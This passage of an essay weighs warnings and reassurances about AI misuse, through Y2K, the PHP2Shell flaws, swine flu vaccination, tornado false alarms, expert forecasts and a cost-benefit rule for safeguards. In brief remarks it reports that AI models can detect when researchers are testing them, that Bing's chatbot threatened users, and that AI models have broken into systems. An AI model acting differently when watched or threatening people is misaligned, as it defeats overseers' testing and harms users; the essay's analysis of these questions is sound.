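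Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, is more convincing about a particular case. In October 2026 hackers attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets, and Marcus wrote that AI agents "may have" helped. Lawson notes that the page Marcus linked to didn't mention AI agents. Experts quoted by Politico thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on equipment that was needlessly exposed to the internet. An academic told the Associated Press that an AI company's experiment might have caused the attack. Lawson calls such hedging strategic ambiguity, because readers will supply the missing connection themselves. The ambiguity need not be deliberate, but a claim that AI may have been involved should not change anyone's estimate if no evidence supports it.

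Lawson also accuses Marcus of conflating bank intrusions, deepfakes and the freezer attack into a single growing threat. He makes a similar mistake when he treats thirty years of very different warnings as the same failed prediction.

### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century programs stored the year as two digits to save space, and programmers realised that these programs would confuse 2000 with 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and aircraft would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations. When the date came, hardly anything went wrong. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* reports that an American spy satellite stopped working for a few days.

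After the Y2K computer bug caused little disruption, some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, and others that the repairs had worked. The preparedness paradox is that when people successfully prevent a disaster, the lack of damage makes the danger look smaller than it was. A quiet New Year was very probable if the repairs had succeeded and just as probable if they had been unnecessary, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it can't settle the argument.

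Places that did little to prepare are better evidence, because the two explanations differ on what should have happened there. If the repairs prevented a disaster, the unprepared places should have suffered one. The Irish Times notes that Russia, China and small African countries spent little and had few problems. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows observed that their trains ran and their nuclear power plants did not melt down. She called the affair a panic, but accepted that it had been a plausible one that engineers took very seriously.

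Defenders of the Y2K repairs responded within weeks. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that poorer countries, as well as Russia and eastern Europe, depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. It adds that many business systems did have small failures, which stayed small because of the work thousands of people had done. Scientific American likewise questioned how much the bug could have affected a nomad in central Asia.

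The comparison therefore needs places that differ only in preparation. Italy comes closer. It was a rich country with plenty of computers, and it spent little on preparation but seemed to do about as well as the United States. But Italian companies used American software that its makers had already repaired. It would be better to compare schools or small firms in the same town, some of which had prepared and some of which had not. It would also be better to run a direct test, with engineers setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and watching what happened.

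Some evidence about the Y2K bug was also available before 2000. Programs that calculate future dates should have begun to fail early, and the research firm Gartner suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000. Quiggin's *Y2K* says that as 1999 passed without a serious incident, a minority predicted that little would happen even to schools, businesses and countries that had done almost nothing to prepare. They recommended thorough checks for critical systems and, for most others, "fix on failure", which means repairing a fault when it appears. Their forecast deserves more credit than the same opinion in January 2000 because it could have turned out wrong.

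Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. That seems right, but a response can be much too large even when the danger is real, so his conclusion doesn't mean that the bug was a myth or that all the repairs were wasted.

The preparedness paradox is also easy to abuse. Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can say the warning prevented it, and if we always accept this, no warning can ever be shown to be wrong. People who credit a precaution should be able to point to a case where it was missing and the outcome was worse. For AI misuse, one such comparison is between models with safeguards and open models whose users can remove them.

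### A fresh dispute over PHP

People had the same argument in October 2026 about two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs weren't fixed. Whittaker reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that a team called Calif then worked out how to exploit them, with some help from AI. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take complete control of a server.

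The makers of PHP issued an emergency patch on 21 October. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported experts' warnings that attacks had already begun, and European government websites went offline. A day later the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, adds that Japan's banks had gone offline. On 23 October Häggström called the previous days "probably the worst the world has ever seen" for cybersecurity, which was alarmist given what officials had reported.

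Confirmation came more slowly than the warnings had suggested. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, wrote that the security community faced growing scrutiny because of the delay. On 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in an operation with targets in four countries. Two days later, Whittaker judged that people had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

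This case is easier to judge than the year 2000 problem because people could count the attackers' attempts. The attempts and break-ins show that the danger was real, but not how bad it would have been without the repair. Quick updates and Cloudflare's filters may have prevented most of the damage, but Germany's cybersecurity agency suggested another explanation, that the flaws were harder to exploit than people had expected. Investigators could test the two explanations by looking at servers that had neither the update nor a filter. If attackers took over most of those servers within days, the emergency was real, but if most survived, the difficulty of the attack prevented more damage than the response did.

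### What false alarms cost

Preparing for a harm that isn't coming can waste money and injure people. One of Hansen and Tickner's four confirmed false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

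About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, had affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 of the vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came, but the programme cost more than $100 million, and the government later paid another $83 million in compensation.

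Hansen and Tickner think that, even in hindsight, the decision was not obviously an overreaction to the evidence of the time. But an adviser had suggested a less drastic option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, though some members privately thought that distribution would take too long. Two studies, one of six volunteers and one of monkeys, also suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme continued. So a warning can be reasonable at first and become alarmist if people repeat it unchanged after the evidence has weakened.

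The other harm from false alarms is that people stop listening, as in the fable. Tornado warnings are a good way to study this, because there are thousands of them and it soon becomes clear which were false. About 75% are false, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

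The areas may have differed in ways that the study's statistical controls missed, and the survey evidence is more mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, suggests that forecasters may worry too much about complacency. Other survey research found that people's beliefs about false alarms had little to do with the actual number in their county. The actual number still predicted how they responded to a warning, so people may learn from experience without keeping an accurate count.

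Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as earlier warnings prevented, so the weather service could not reduce casualties simply by warning more readily. Greater accuracy could reduce them, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that a fall in the national false-alarm rate over those years cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

Warnings about AI misuse probably have a cry-wolf effect too, but nobody has measured it, and it would be harder to measure than the effect for tornado warnings. A tornado warning gives a place and a time, so everyone can see within hours whether it was right. Many warnings about AI give neither. The public then can't tell which forecasters have a good record, and a careless warning can lead people to ignore careful ones.

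## How much weight expert warnings and reassurances carry

When nobody can check a forecaster's record, people often judge the forecast by what the forecaster stands to gain. They ask whether the head of an AI company who calls AI dangerous profits from the fear, or whether the head of a chip company who calls it safe wants to keep selling chips to AI developers. These are fair questions, but the answers are weaker evidence about whether the forecast is right than people tend to think.

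### Would they say it anyway?

An expert's statement is evidence if the expert would be more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. If the expert would be equally likely to make it either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely it is to be true.

Suppose a city has 1,000 old apartment buildings, 200 of which have dangerous wiring. A firm that sells rewiring inspects them all. It warns the tenants of 190 dangerous buildings, but also the tenants of 640 safe ones, because it earns money from every job. The landlords, who would have to pay for the work, warn their tenants in only 60 of the dangerous buildings and 8 of the safe ones. In every other case, the firm or the landlord says that the wiring is safe. Tenants who know these habits should start with a 20% chance that their own building is dangerous, and adjust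 it according to who says what:

| Speaker | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring firm | 23% | 6% |
| Landlord | 88% | 15% |

The firm gives a warning in 95% of dangerous buildings and 80% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so its warning is only weak evidence of danger. The landlords' warnings have a ratio of 30. The firm's reassurances deserve more attention than the landlords', because the firm turns down work when it gives one. Tenants who treat the firm's warning as a sign of safety are mistaken, because it doesn't lower the chance of danger below the initial 20%.

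A sincere warning can still be uninformative. An electrician who sincerely believes all old wiring is dangerous would warn the tenants of all 1,000 buildings, so the tenants would learn nothing about their own building. When people give a warning even though doing so harms them, we learn that they probably believe what they say. How likely they are to be right depends on what they have seen and whether they would have changed their minds if they had seen something else.

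Motives also matter less when other people can check the claim. Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe Claude Mythos Preview as a powerful hacker, but AISI ran its own tests. Readers of Anthropic's report on the five scientists, however, have to take the company's word for much of it.

### The charge that AI companies profit from fear

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI executives with tobacco executives in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the findings about smoking by asking for more evidence, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination look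 small and lets the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control what they have made.

The evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of an open letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about extinction. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules the industry had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

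This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with a simpler explanation, that AI improved quickly in 2023 and many people became frightened. Kayser-Bril also points out that even the nuclear industry never used fear to sell itself and always played down its risks. This counts against the theory, because if frightening governments were generally profitable, we would expect more industries to do it. AI may be an exception, since customers pay for powerful models and a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.

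In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, for example by asking for requirements that only large companies can afford. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", and *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected it too.

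Kayser-Bril thinks that AI companies spread fear to escape regulation, whereas Sacks thinks Anthropic spreads it to obtain regulation. Both could be right if the companies want to avoid rules about present harms but welcome rules about future ones. But if people treat both weak and strict laws as proof of the same motive, no law could be evidence against it. It is also unclear whether an AI company that warns about AI resembles the rewiring firm or the landlord, because the warning may attract customers and investors as well as regulators.

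In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, Sacks pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to create it (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told the companies to go ahead, but to stop seeking an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and asking for an approval process that would replace product liability.

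A company's warning would deserve more weight if the company slowed down alone and lost money by doing so. A refusal to slow down alone is harder to interpret. A company that sincerely feared the technology might refuse because it expected its rivals to build it anyway. It would then ask for a joint slowdown and the legal exemption to arrange one, but so would a company that wanted a cartel.

The usual reply to these charges is that they commit the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make a version of this reply in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian news site Newslaundry. They think there should be a camp for people who believe both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone, since "the two are not mutually exclusive".

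Nobody has to take an executive's word that AI is dangerous. If a warning comes with no evidence, it is reasonable to give it little weight because the speaker profits from it. But it is a fallacy to conclude for that reason that the danger is unreal, or to ignore evidence the speaker has supplied. If Anthropic's warnings had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning they were equally likely whether or not the danger was real, they would not change the probability of an AI-assisted attack, and we would estimate it from the tests, trials and incident records.

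### Those who gain from reassurance

The same test applies to people who say there is little to fear. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, and a slowdown would probably reduce its orders. Sacks told CBS News in September 2026, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He is a venture capitalist (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*), and venture capitalists tend to do better when rules on startups are light. Both men would probably have offered reassurance even if the danger were real, so their reassurance, like the landlord's, should lower our estimate of the danger only slightly. It shouldn't raise the estimate, and Sacks may be right that some of the reaction was panic.

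Kayser-Bril's story about tobacco fits reassurance better than alarm. In a court case in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. An AI company could defend itself in the same way by citing a trial that found no significant uplift. The company could still be right that the evidence is weak, so critics would need to ask how large an effect the trial could have detected.

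Experts can have their reputations at stake as well as money. A biosecurity researcher may find it easier to get grants if people are worried, and a professor famous for scepticism would find it embarrassing to change sides. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) advises scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in how a technology is assessed. Many of the best-informed people on both sides of the AI misuse debate have such a stake, so we can't simply wait for a disinterested expert.

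### The resignations as testimony

Staff who resign in protest seem to be speaking against their own financial interest, which makes their warnings more credible. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his post brought him an enormous audience, but giving up shares in a leading AI company is good evidence of sincerity.

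Coxon's warning is weaker evidence about the danger itself. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone who only wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to have volunteered. He feared that pressure to race would force a company to compromise safety later, but outsiders can make that forecast too. The evidence of danger he cited, recent break-ins by AI models, was already public. His inside knowledge counts for more when he describes how the models behave, for example that they can detect when researchers are testing them.

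Hubinger's reply is in one way more striking, because he still worked at Anthropic when he wrote it. He said that Coxon was correct and, as Stanciuc reports, that the company had no plan yet. A marketing department might like a researcher to call the company's product powerful, but not to say that the company has no plan for the danger.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He repeated the criticism a week later in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

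Robinson had watched OpenAI's culture for years, so his account of how carefully the company works deserves much more weight than what Coxon says about the end of humanity. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It would very probably have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement should carry little weight unless the company supports it with details. Even if Robinson is right, carelessness at OpenAI makes misuse more likely only if its models can give attackers serious help, and his account is not evidence about whether they can.

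It also matters who speaks. In companies with thousands of employees, a few will probably find the risks intolerable however large or small they are, and those few write the public letters. People who leave because they are bored, or stay because they are satisfied, seldom make the news. So the number of resignations is hard to interpret unless we know how many colleagues saw the same things and weren't alarmed.

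### Experts whose forecasts could be checked

A better way to judge experts is to compare their predictions with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Active Site trial, in which beginners attempted laboratory work, some with AI and some without. Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virology experts and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

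| | With internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for beginners without AI was reasonable. If their true success rate were 12%, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about one time in ten. The forecast for beginners with AI was clearly too high. If their true rate were 27%, a group of 77 would almost never produce as few as four successes. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

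The virologists did worst, mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work once was. Their median forecasts with and without AI were only ten points apart, compared with eight for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole sample, so they didn't expect AI to help unusually much. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because none of the differences was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

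The institute also asked for the probability that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028, whether by accident in a laboratory or by attack. A large outbreak was defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the institute reported in its summary that most had lowered theirs slightly. The median fell to 0.2%. Such a small change could be reasonable, because the trial tested one route to harm with models that were about to be replaced.

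Experts made the opposite mistake in an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030. But when the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The superforecasters did no better than the experts, so their one success in the laboratory study is weak grounds for always preferring their forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had already argued for trusting superforecasters over specialists about biological catastrophe, but on what it called scant evidence.

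The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at a median of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Forecasters surveyed after o3 had matched them, but before the Active Site results, still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The two groups were different people, the definitions differed slightly, and some in the second group may not have heard about o3. Still, the comparison suggests that people don't necessarily become as worried as an earlier panel said they would. Anyone who uses such conditional forecasts to decide on safeguards has to allow for that.

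The same field was therefore too complacent about how soon models would pass a written test and too alarmed about how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Adjusting every expert forecast in the same direction can't correct both errors. The experts underestimated the models and overestimated the people using them, which is a reason to ask whether a new forecast about misuse depends mainly on what the models can do or on what their users can do. This pattern comes from only two studies, though, and may not last. The forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and they may have overcorrected.

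### Estimates of extinction

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction in this way, and they vary far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Musk at around 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean literal extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

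Pooling many experts' guesses has limited value. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome arising specifically from humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so the figures partly reflect the wording.

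Estimates of the risk also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50% before the discussion. In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting its effects on the world.

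Sceptics often cite a University College London survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, a closely related fear, and no single worry came close to a majority. For the survey, O'Donovan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 researchers in the summer of 2024, and about one in 13 started it. They sorted 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories.

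The question measured which concern researchers put first, not how likely they thought extinction was or how many worried about it at all. If we asked homeowners what worries them most about their house, few might say fire, although most insure against it. Likewise, a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still name fraud, which is already happening. The 3% figure is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' concerns, and O'Donovan and colleagues can fairly cite it against headlines that suggest otherwise, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their value did not lie in their "predictive power".

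Each survey also fits the views of the people who designed it. Most of the team behind the 2023 survey belongs to an organisation that focuses on existential risk, as O'Donovan and colleagues complain. Their own team includes Stilgoe, who has called talk of such risk a possible smokescreen. These connections don't make the data wrong, and readers can check the questions, which both teams published.

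The two surveys are closer together on misuse. The most common answer in the London survey, at 10.6%, was malicious use, which is what misuse means here. (The survey used "misuse" for a separate category, incorrect or inappropriate use.) In the 2023 survey, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. But Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific case, and Grace and colleagues concede that their question couldn't separate people who thought a scenario was likely from people who thought it would be terrible. Most of these researchers study AI, and judging the risk from engineered viruses also requires knowledge of laboratories and of the people who might want to use such viruses.

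## The burden of proof and the cost of each error

People who agree about how likely an attack is can still disagree about what to do. One may want a company to add safeguards now, and another may prefer to wait until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. They disagree about the burden of proof, meaning who has to supply the evidence and what happens if nobody does. A criminal court acquits the defendant unless the prosecution proves its case, whereas a drug regulator keeps a new medicine off the market unless the manufacturer shows that it works and is reasonably safe.

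These defaults are rules for acting, not beliefs. A juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit, because the court treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than releasing a guilty one. Similarly, someone can think a model is probably harmless and still want safeguards on it.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In a 1953 paper, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

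Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The same finding can also inform many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. A company choosing its filters, a government drafting a law and a university writing rules for its students might all use a trial of whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory, but no single standard of evidence would suit all three.

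Jeffrey's advice is mostly right for the misuse debate. The severity of a possible harm can justify acting on a small probability, but it is not a reason to call the probability large. A hospital has more reason than most buildings to install sprinklers because a fire there would do more harm, not because a fire is more likely. It is alarmist to raise the estimated probability of an attack because the attack would be terrible, and complacent to lower it because safeguards are expensive.

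But scientists can't entirely avoid weighing the consequences of mistakes. Rudner had pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that number. Heather Douglas added in a 2000 paper that similar choices come up much earlier in research. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, experts who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes a miss more likely.

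Laboratory trials of AI involve the same kind of judgement. In the Active Site trial, for example, researchers had to decide which participants had requested the right pieces of DNA. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the doubtful cases and showing how counting them differently changes the result.

### A rule for acting

If scientists supply a probability, a decision-maker can combine it with the costs. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's yearly cost. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but someone also has to pay *C*. The precaution is worth buying if

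*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*L* × *r*). A shopkeeper who can halve the risk of a $50,000 burglary with a $300 alarm should buy it if the yearly chance of a burglary is above 1.2%. Nobody has to show that a burglary is likely.

Now suppose a package of safeguards on AI models costs $100 million a year and removes half the risk that AI adds of an outbreak doing $1 trillion of damage. The threshold is

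$100 million ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.5) = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of the Active Site trial. If AI accounts for a tenth of that risk, its share fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, which is the threshold. On that assumption, the expected benefit of the safeguards fell from $150 million a year to $100 million, equal to their annual cost.

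The cost of the package, the half and the tenth are all invented. The $1 trillion comes from the survey, where it is the minimum size of a large outbreak, so the average loss could be much greater. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's central estimate would be a loss of $25 trillion, and the threshold would fall to 0.0008%.

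The forecasts are real, but the middle half of the original ones ran from 0.005% to 1%. A tenth of each gives a range from one fortieth of the threshold to five times the threshold. A government therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether to buy the package, but it can use it to see which disagreements would change the answer. Whether the package costs $100 million or $120 million matters much less than AI's share of the risk.

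The survey gives some idea of how large that share could become. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of beginners with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. Under that scenario, the median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If AI accounts for the whole 0.4-point increase, the increase is 20 times the threshold, and the package would be worth $2 billion a year. If another trial like Active Site's could settle a decision of this size, its cost would be small by comparison.

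The rule also has to be applied to one precaution at a time. A second package that halved the remaining risk would remove only a quarter of the original risk. At the same price, its threshold would be 0.04%, so it can make sense to buy the first package but not the second.

### Objections to the rule

The best-known objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Nick Bostrom later retold with Blaise Pascal as the victim. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But the mugger can always promise a reward big enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts, so anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities by values has to hand over the wallet.

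The rule for precautions has the same weakness. Suppose someone counts the end of civilisation as a loss of a thousand years of the world's economic output, or about $100 quadrillion. The $100 million package would then be worth buying if it halved a risk of one in 500 million. No evidence could distinguish that risk from one in 500 billion, which would not justify the package. A precaution could also have an equally tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rule gives no reason to ignore it.

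It is reasonable to refuse to act on a probability that is supported by neither a record of similar events nor a checked mechanism. The worked example is not a Pascal's mugging, since insurers routinely deal with yearly risks of one in 5,000. But AI's share of the outbreak risk was a guess, and multiplying it by $1 trillion gives a result that is no more reliable than the guess.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for regulating any activity that might be dangerous and hasn't been shown to be safe. Sunstein argues that these versions rule out every option, because regulation can be dangerous too. For example, a filter that stops a terrorist may also delay a vaccine. By the estimate from before the trial, the safeguards were worth $50 million a year more than they cost. That advantage would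 disappear if they also slowed medical research enough to raise the yearly chance of an equally costly natural epidemic by one in 20,000.

This is an argument for counting the risks on both sides, which the rule can do if *C* includes the harm a precaution might cause. Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. A false alarm may also do harm if it makes people less willing to heed the next warning.

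The rule also doesn't account for who pays. Suppose 100,000 scientists and ten would-be attackers use a model, and a filter stops nine of the attackers but wrongly blocks 1% of the scientists. That is 1,000 scientists, more than 100 for every attacker stopped. If each loses one day's work worth $500, the total cost is only $500,000, but if this happens every week, it is $26 million a year. The scientists bear this cost, though the filter protects everybody.

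Companies can reduce this burden by exempting researchers they have vetted. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system, which requires an established relationship with the company and a record of following its rules. A large university can probably meet those conditions more easily than a new laboratory in a poor country, so vetting may reduce the total burden but concentrate it on the people with the fewest alternatives.

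### The evidence dilemma

Good evidence would make all these calculations easier, but policymakers have to decide whether to act before they have it. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to a danger that arrives before the evidence does.

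Delay is a particular problem with AI because the best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Companies own much of the relevant evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Even when they share their results, tests done before a model's release don't reliably predict how people will use it. More research would improve those predictions, but it wouldn't make companies publish their records.

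For the most serious harms, Shah and colleagues accept that preparation has to begin before there is clear evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. Preparing doesn't have to mean imposing every restriction at once. In a post for METR, Righetti distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when those safeguards have to work reliably. A company can build a filter early, for example, without blocking any scientists until it switches the filter on. The adviser who suggested making and storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 had a similar idea.

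Preparing in this way gives people more time, but they still have to decide when to use what they have prepared. It also works only if they can act later, and the developer of an open model can't.

### Rules that wait for evidence and rules that produce it

Researchers who want AI policy to follow the evidence disagree about how much governments should do before that evidence is available. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily to addressing it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

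They mainly argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and companies that face regulation pay for much of the research. They also warn that an industry can call for more evidence just to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did.

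Casper and colleagues also point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row about one time in 20. But engineers had also warned about the seals that failed, so people ignored evidence as well as lacking it.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models, while process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to introduce reporting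 rules sooner, because those rules would reduce the uncertainty.

They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one. They add that a company with no duty to keep records has a reason not to write down the dangers it finds, because a lawyer could later use the document against it. If so, a lack of documented problems is weak evidence that there are none.

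Casper and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the burdens of such rules. They call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which may be true of filling in a form, but a full outside assessment takes money and skilled people. They also complain that five of the 2024 essay's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a good reason to read the essay carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

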